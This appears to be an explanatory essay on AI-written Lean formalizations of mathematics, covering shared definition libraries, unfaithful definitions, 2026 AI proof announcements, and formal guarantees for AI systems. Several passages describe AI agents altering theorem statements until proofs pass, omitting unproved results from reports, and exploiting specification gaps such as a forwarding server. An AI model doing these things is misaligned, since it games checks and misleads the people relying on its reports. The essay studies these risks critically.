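The 440-hour estimate is for reviewing each theorem separately. Suppose 100 theorems in one field each need 20 definitions. Reviewers have to check 2,000 definitions if every author writes their own, but only 60 if the authors share a library of 60. Another hundred theorems about the same objects would add no definitions to check. With a shared library, the reading grows with the number of new concepts instead of the number of theorems.

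Mathlib already saves readers a lot of work in this way. Hartnett reported in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that Buzzard and two colleagues had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions to define perfectoid spaces, an important recent idea in geometry. No reader of a theorem about perfectoid spaces could check all of those from scratch. Shen and colleagues looked at 200 theorems from Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statements of 64 use only terms from Mathlib and Lean's core, so readers have no project definitions to read.

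An error in a shared definition affects every theorem that uses it, and so does a correction. The numerical analysis library described in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* therefore requires agents to reconsider the review of every claim whose meaning depends on a changed definition. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library for the theory of language generation, records which declarations each human audit covered and reopens only the audits that a change affects.

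Somebody also has to check the shared definitions. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes that researchers in a field build their own library. People would attest that its statements match the mathematics, but nobody would read the proofs. People who already know the concepts would then do the reading. This approach suits a field with a stable vocabulary better than one where each paper introduces new terms.

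Machine-written libraries may not share their contents as well as Mathlib does. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared four libraries written by AI with three written or reviewed by people. The AI systems marked 14% to 37% of their declarations as private, so no other file can use them, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-reviewed libraries. In two of the AI-written libraries, more than half of the text was in declarations that the library used exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. The other two AI-written libraries were close to the smaller human-reviewed libraries on this measure. These counts combine definitions and lemmas, so they are only indirect evidence of how much reading a reader of definitions would save.

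### Grothendieck's vanishing theorem

Ilin and Nugent's 2026 case study, *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, examined the definitions that AI agents write. It used Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which concerns sheaf cohomology, a way of describing a space by a sequence of abelian groups (groups in which the order of combining two elements doesn't matter). For a large class of spaces, the theorem says that these groups are all zero beyond the space's dimension. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand, gave Claude Code a textbook proof and told it to follow that proof. After nine days it had a version of about 5,000 lines that compiled with no gaps.

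One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing those lines as a contribution to a library. Agents worked through a checklist made from the review for about two weeks, and then the same expert reviewed the code again.

| What the first review criticized | What the second review found |
|---|---|
| Confusing file names and organization | Fixed |
| Intermediate theorems too narrow to reuse | Every requested change made, but the agents found almost no others themselves |
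| Proofs that unpacked definitions repeatedly instead of using general lemmas about them | Partly fixed, though the new collection of lemmas was bloated |
| Long, hard-to-read proofs | Better, but uneven |
| Dozens of overly specific or unnecessary definitions | No noticeable improvement |

The agents did well when a request had a clear finishing point. Several theorems assumed a special kind of exact sequence when any exact sequence would do, and the agents generalized all of these theorems. They did much worse when they had to anticipate what other people might need. When asked for basic lemmas about cohomology, they added a new one whenever a proof needed one, and ended up with a file of almost 800 lines. Ilin and Nugent think a person would have picked out a few important properties.

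Of the 62 definitions the agents wrote, the expert thought only one was done properly. It extended to closed sets a construction that Mathlib already had for open sets, so the agents had a good model to copy. Of the others, one saved a single character of typing, and two gave different names to essentially the same thing. Another had a long name that mentioned cohomology and filtered colimits, although it had nothing to do with either and was equivalent to a definition already in Mathlib.

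The result of 1 in 62 is striking, though it comes from one project, judged by one expert against Mathlib's demanding standards, and the agents were from spring 2026.

### Faithfulness and library design

None of those 61 definitions casts doubt on the theorem. Ilin and Nugent wrote its statement entirely in Mathlib's terms, so the agents couldn't make it trivially true by defining something conveniently. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can ignore all 62 definitions. Their faults are in *library design*: the definitions are too narrow, redundant or awkward to use. The missing dimension in OpenAI's theorem is a fault of *faithfulness* because it changes the theorem's meaning, though the Lean code may be good in every other respect.

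Design matters to people checking claims as well as to library maintainers, because a badly designed definition adds to the reading later. If the next project can't use it, that project will need another one, and a reviewer will have to check both. Agents in the vanishing project, for instance, defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on an ordinary topological space, though the idea is much more general. If a later theorem used this definition where its source meant the general one, it would cover only part of the claim, and the design fault would make the formal statement unfaithful to its source.

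Unfaithful definitions also introduce errors into the statements that use them. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) cites a project whose agents sometimes replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition. Later statements about manifolds were then wrong, however carefully the agents had written them.

### Tau Ceti

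Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that Palomar lets authors import, is an attempt to build shared definitions on a large scale without people reading them first. By November 2026 it had 6.5 million lines and 366,101 declarations, according to Asher and Pellegrino, compared with about 2.4 million lines and 254,173 declarations in Mathlib. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it with academic and industry partners.

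People decide what goes into the library by writing roadmaps, mostly in prose with a little Lean, and other people review changes to the roadmaps. AI systems write all of the library's code, and AI reviewers check each proposed contribution against rubrics that people wrote. The rubrics require the reviewers to be adversarial and to look for misformalizations and vacuous statements. They also cover design, including whether a definition is general enough and whether it duplicates something. The reviewers can block a contribution, ask for changes or approve it.

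Tau Ceti's project description calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and doesn't claim that initial review is enough to establish trust. The project expects trust to come later, as more theorems build on the definitions and connect them to the rest of mathematics. It is also working on ways to audit long chains of definitions quickly.

Mathematicians come to trust each other's definitions in a similar way, but much of the later work on Tau Ceti's definitions is done by AI systems inside the project. Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists only two other packages that depend on the library. An agent that can't prove a roadmap theorem from a faulty definition may alter the Lean version of the theorem until the proof works. The roadmaps reduce this danger because people decide in advance which results the library should contain, but they are mostly prose, so somebody still has to compare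 the Lean theorems with them.

### What later theorems reveal

A wrong definition usually makes some expected theorem false, so every attempt to prove it fails. Which theorems expose the mistake depends on whether the definition is too broad or too narrow.

Suppose an agent defines a prime number as a whole number n, at least 2, that divides 2ⁿ − 2. By Fermat's little theorem, every real prime has this property. A reviewer who tested every number up to 340 would find no mistakes. The agent could also prove several theorems a reader would expect, such as that there are infinitely many "primes" and that every whole number above 1 is a product of them.

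But the definition is wrong. The number 341 is 11 × 31, and it divides 2³⁴¹ − 2, so it counts as prime. The two theorems don't expose this because they only require that there be enough primes, and letting in a few extra numbers can't make them false. Euclid's lemma, that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors, does expose it, because 341 divides 11 × 31 without dividing 11 or 31.

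A definition can also admit too few objects. If nothing satisfies it, every theorem about "all" such objects is true, and only testing an example would reveal the mistake. A useful set of checks includes objects that should qualify, objects that shouldn't, and at least one property that only the right objects have. For a definition of primes, Euclid's lemma is such a property, since the numbers above 1 that satisfy it are exactly the primes. A Lean proof that the definition is equivalent to this property for numbers above 1 would leave very little to review.

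Someone should choose these checks before the agent starts proving, because an agent that fails to prove Euclid's lemma could leave it out and report only the theorems it proved. For a similar reason, the agent instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid definitions that make a goal vacuously true and tell agents to leave a faithful statement unproved if they can't prove it. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers checked each target's definitions against the sources and later uses, and mathematicians settled ambiguities before they could spread to dependent tasks.

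The checks needn't be expensive. Pan and colleagues had agents state a few basic properties of new definitions without proving them. Model judges that saw these properties were better at spotting definitions that would cause problems later, and the extra work cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions. The researchers also found that problems often appeared only in much later results that depended on a definition, so a definition that passes the first few checks may still be wrong.

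### Whether models have become better at definitions

Rothgang said in February 2026 that definitions are the bottleneck, a common view among people who build libraries. Ilin and Nugent likewise recommend that experts spend their limited time on definitions, theorem statements and overall organization, and leave narrow repairs to agents. Results from *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, also fit this view. Models there must choose how to represent every concept in a claim, and the formal theorem needed revision in 31% of cases, compared with 15% for formal proofs.

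The best recent evidence on the models themselves is an October 2026 study by Pan and colleagues. Several frontier models wrote Lean versions of definitions from introductory textbooks on eight subjects, about 13 per subject. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to state about 50 later results per subject using each model's definitions. A model's set of definitions for a subject failed if any result required revising a definition or adding a wrapper around one, or if GPT-5.6 Sol could not state a result faithfully. Depending on the model, 25% to 50% of the sets passed.

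One bad definition is enough to fail a set, so if faults occur independently, a pass rate of 25% to 50% for a set of 13 means that roughly 5% to 10% of the definitions are faulty. That is far lower than 61 out of 62, but the two studies measured different things. A definition can be too clumsy for a Mathlib expert and still let an agent state 50 later results. Pan and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to report its own workarounds, so they may have missed some failures.

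Part of the problem is the source text. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the textbook definitions to include unstated conventions and edge cases, the models' average pass rate rose to as much as 77.5%. But they had used the later results to work out what was missing. A project starting on a new theory wouldn't have that information, so it would probably gain less.

Companies report more progress than these studies do. In November 2026, the startup Axiom announced that its agents had turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Its chief executive told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that an in-house expert first taught the agents taste and that they later picked it up on their own. This may be true, and a library that size would be a good place to test the claim,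 but the article reports no outside review of the definitions.

Nobody seems to have compared how models from February and October handle the same definitions. Pan and colleagues' benchmark, ReuseBench, would make that comparison fairly easy. It would show whether models now write definitions that later work can use, though an expert would still have to judge whether those definitions belong in a shared library.

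## What a reader can conclude from an AI-verified claim

An announcement that an AI result is "formally verified" bundles several claims, and a different person or program vouches for each.

| Claim | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The kernel accepted the proof | Lean's kernel, and any other kernels that somebody ran |
| The proof has no gaps or extra assumptions | `#print axioms` or Comparator |
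| The proved statement is the published one | Comparator, if somebody put the published statement in a separate file |
| The formal statement is faithful | Whoever reviewed the statement and its definitions |
| The result is new and matters | Specialists in the subject |

Programs can check the first three, although the kernel itself can have faults. Lean's developers found and fixed one in July 2026. People or models have to read the result to judge its faithfulness and importance, and announcements often don't say who did.

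News reports tend to blur what has been verified. A "sorry" count of zero doesn't rule out added axioms or show what the theorems mean, but Quartz (2026) reported in August that the repository for ten OpenAI results had a count of zero and took this to mean that every step was fully verified.

### Three releases from 2026

Those ten results came out on 1 August in a 249-page document. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI says the main result on each problem had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each.

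The same month, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

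| | OpenAI's ten results | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Anthropic's zeta result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | All ten | About 42% of main results | Yes, and it passes Comparator |
| Who checked the mathematics | Nobody named | Outside mathematicians, after release | Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts |
| Who checked the Lean statements | Nobody named | Not reported | Nobody named |
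| Responsibility | OpenAI accepts it for correctness | OpenAI promises quick fixes and keeps old versions public | No explicit statement |
| Changes since | None recorded in the announcement | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised within days, others later | Paper revised for clarity and history |

Anthropic names the most people involved. Its mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied and validated Claude's paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it on short notice. Claude wrote the Lean version with Eric Easley, another staff member, but Anthropic doesn't say who compared the Lean statement with the paper's.

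There are infinitely many zeros, so "67.2% of them" has no meaning without a way to count them. The usual way is to take the zeros up to some height, find the share that lie on the line, and see what happens to that share as the height grows without limit. A Lean statement that required only *some* height at which the share exceeds 67.2% would be trivial, because the lowest zero is on the line, which makes the share just above it 100%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's file contains this mistake, and the bound is true anyway, because the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis puts all these zeros on the line. That proof also made the August result much less important within three months.

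Checking the OpenAI statements takes more specialized knowledge. One of the ten results is that non-sofic groups exist. Roughly, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it, with errors as small as one likes. Suppose the Lean definition left out the allowance for small errors. Fewer groups would then count as sofic, and it would be easy to prove that a non-sofic group exists, because mathematicians have known for decades of groups that have no exact imitation. The kernel and Comparator would both accept the proof. Again, there is no sign that OpenAI made this mistake, but a reader can rule it out only by reading the definition or trusting somebody who has.

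### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722 released, but that isn't an error rate, because it covers only what people found in a few days and includes some minor revisions.

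Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, who later documented the checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. He worries about the proofs that had no Lean verification, which were more than half of the total.

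Lean wouldn't have caught the other kind of error, a mismatch between the formal statement and the theorem. The theorem about a two-dimensional shape is from this collection, and it has a complete Lean proof even though its Lean version doesn't require two dimensions. OpenAI disclosed that mismatch itself, and the disclosure helps a reader more than the word "verified" does.

Some reports overstated the collection's backing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted, had confirmed the breakthroughs. But Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that OpenAI consulted the group about how to release the work, and that this didn't amount to approval of the proofs. In Mediafax's *OpenAI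 publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group calls publication a first step towards human understanding of the results.

OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, although the group had recommended it. The prompts would show reviewers what somebody asked the model to prove. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, a reviewer of those results has no independent text to compare the Lean statements with, and can check only that they match the model's own manuscript.

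Verification doesn't show whether the results matter. Kevin Buzzard went through thirty of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant. One of those he looked at had a Lean proof.

### The proof in the paper

When a paper comes with a Lean proof, Lean may not have checked the argument in the paper, even if all the other claims hold. Readers will naturally assume that it did.

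In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of that argument. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the expression equals 1. Astra's Lean proof used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is therefore verified even though the written proof is still wrong.

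They found something similar in a much longer proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. A lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, which makes it weaker. The paper and the Lean proof also differ in a bound involving the fluid's pressure and in the argument for that bound.

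Bastounis and colleagues say this happens because the AI revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in that loop rewards staying close to the paper. If the paper contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from the paper's text.

They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. OpenAI can also fairly point out that, in its repository, it promises formalizations of the paper's "results" and doesn't mention the paper's arguments. But the lemma is one of those results, and anyone who cites it for the bound with m + 4 derivatives is relying on something the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish.

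This sort of mismatch may be quick to find. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about the two passages, it identified each discrepancy in under four minutes. They had told it where to look, and confirming the answers by hand took much longer. But OpenAI could still have run such a comparison on every lemma before publishing.

Their paper also argues that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. The difficulty is resolving ambiguities, since whether a phrase means anything can depend on an unsolved problem. For example, "the smallest even number above 2 that isn't a sum of two primes" refers to a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. This rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly. It doesn't show how often a program errs on the papers people write, and human translators can't avoid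 the same difficulty.

A reader can conclude even less when a company withholds the proof. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it, so nobody else can check any of the claims in the table above.

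### Who answers for the result

In June 2026 a working group of sixteen, convened by Jim Portegies, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Under the declaration, when mathematicians publish work done with automated tools, responsibility for the correctness and adequacy of the arguments stays "exclusively with the human authors". They are also solely responsible for complete and accurate citations.

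The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they used, including language models and proof assistants, in a separate section of each paper. It accepts press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review but not a replacement for it. It warns that AI can produce formalizations that look right but are wrong, because the hard part is translating between what the computer stores and what people mean. For results from automated tools, it suggests that mathematical organizations might require a human description of the central arguments or an outside review before submission.

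Under the declaration, both credit and responsibility belong to people. OpenAI partly agrees. In its August announcement it accepts responsibility for the correctness of the ten results, but says that claiming human authorship of a proof the AI generated would misrepresent who did the work. The disagreement over credit matters less to a reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true. That reader needs someone who will answer questions and correct mistakes, and "we take responsibility", from a company, doesn't identify anyone. OpenAI did better in October, when it withdrew the faulty manuscripts within a day and kept the earlier versions public.

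The declaration is harder to apply to somebody like Alpöge, who wasn't yet expert in parts of the Riemann proof he announced. He could reasonably take responsibility for the formal statement and the checks, and rely on the kernel for the proof's correctness. But the declaration also makes authors responsible for whether the arguments are adequate, and nobody can judge that without understanding them.

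People also have an incentive to publish a theorem before there is a readable account of it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post written the day after OpenAI's announcement, describes Lean as a new kind of time stamp that lets people claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, held back one of his own results because its Lean verification hadn't finished. Waiting for verification probably keeps some wrong proofs from being published.

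### Specifications for software and AI systems

Reviewers can usually compare a formal version of a theorem with an existing text, but they often can't do this for verified software, because the specification is the first precise account of what anyone wanted the software to do.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that its transfer program works. Somebody writes that after a transfer between two different accounts, the sender's balance must be the old balance minus the amount, and the recipient's must be the old balance plus the amount. This specification looks complete, but it lets the program create money if the balances are natural numbers in Lean, where 5 − 8 = 0. A customer who has 5 and sends 8 ends up with 0, while the recipient gains 8. The program provably meets its specification, even though the two balances now total 3 more than before.

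A reviewer can't look up whether the program should refuse the transfer or allow an overdraft, because that is for the bank to decide, and perhaps nobody there has thought about it. The reviewer can still write down a property the program ought to have, such as that transfers never change the total amount of money, and try to prove it. Here the proof fails, which shows that the bank has a decision to make.

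Specifications are easier to review for some software than for others. A compiler translates programs from one language to another, and its output should behave as the original program does, so reviewers can check its specification against the definition of the original language. The French railway payroll that De Millo and colleagues mention is at the other extreme, because its specification could be as long and error-prone as the program. Verification moves the risk of error from the program to the specification, so it helps most when the specification is much shorter than the program.

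Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" typically combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the model is right. The case for trying this has become stronger because long proofs used to be very expensive, and the releases above suggest that AI can now write them at a reasonable price. People can also read and argue about a short specification, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

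But making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with the specification or the model. For example, engineers can precisely state the narrow guarantee that an AI agent can send messages only to addresses on an approved list, and the verified operating system kernel seL4 shows that people can prove useful properties of real software. But if one approved address belongs to a server that forwards whatever it receives, the agent can reach anyone, and the theorem is still true. To cover this case, the model has to include that server and whatever the server connects to.

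A guarantee that the agent will cause no serious harm is much harder to write because it needs a formal definition of harm and a model of how people will react to what the agent does. There is no textbook to compare these with, and there are no known equivalent forms to test them against, as there were for the Riemann hypothesis. People could easily make the mistake Barwise warned about and treat a proof about the model as a proof about the world.

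An AI system may also search for plans that satisfy its specification. A gap in the specification that ordinary software would almost never reach then becomes a serious problem, because a capable system looking for the easiest acceptable plan may find it. Provers already do something similar when a misformalization makes a hard problem easy. Formal guarantees therefore seem most useful for the software around an AI system, such as its permissions and isolation barriers, where a specification can be short and mostly has to describe other software.

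### Questions a non-expert can ask

None of these questions requires any knowledge of Lean.

1. *Does the main result itself have a Lean proof?* If it doesn't, treat it as a manuscript that nobody has refereed, even if other results in the same release have Lean proofs.

2. *Has anyone outside the company rebuilt the proof, listed its axioms and run a second kernel?* If so, it is reasonable to be almost certain that the formal statement is a theorem. This says nothing yet about the English claim.

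3. *Who wrote the formal statement, and when?* The best answer is that other people wrote it before there was a proof to protect, as with the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. If the system that found the proof also wrote the statement and the definitions, everything depends on who has read them since.

4. *Who has read the statement and all its definitions?* A named specialist who reads Lean is good evidence, though the *Annals* audits show that specialists miss errors too. A specialist and an AI audit together are better. If only models have read it, small audits suggest that a few percent of the statements they accept are wrong, and the share could be much higher among claimed solutions to famous problems. If nobody has read it, the Lean proof is weak evidence for the English claim.

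5. *What does the formal statement say in plain English, with every condition included?* Comparing the answer with the headline can reveal that "generalized" covers only one family of functions, or that a condition has gone missing. The comparison is only as good as the translation, so it should come from someone other than the company.

6. *Did Lean check the paper's argument or only its theorem?* If only the theorem, rely on the theorem and treat the lemmas and explanations in the paper as unchecked.

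7. *Who thinks the result is new and important?* Lean provides no evidence on this. A company's own selection provides a little, and specialists with no stake in the announcement provide much more, but they may take months.

8. *Who will correct it, and where will the correction appear?* A named person and a public list of changes don't make the claim more likely to be true today. They do make it worth checking again in a month, since OpenAI's first withdrawals came within a day and other corrections followed over the next several weeks.
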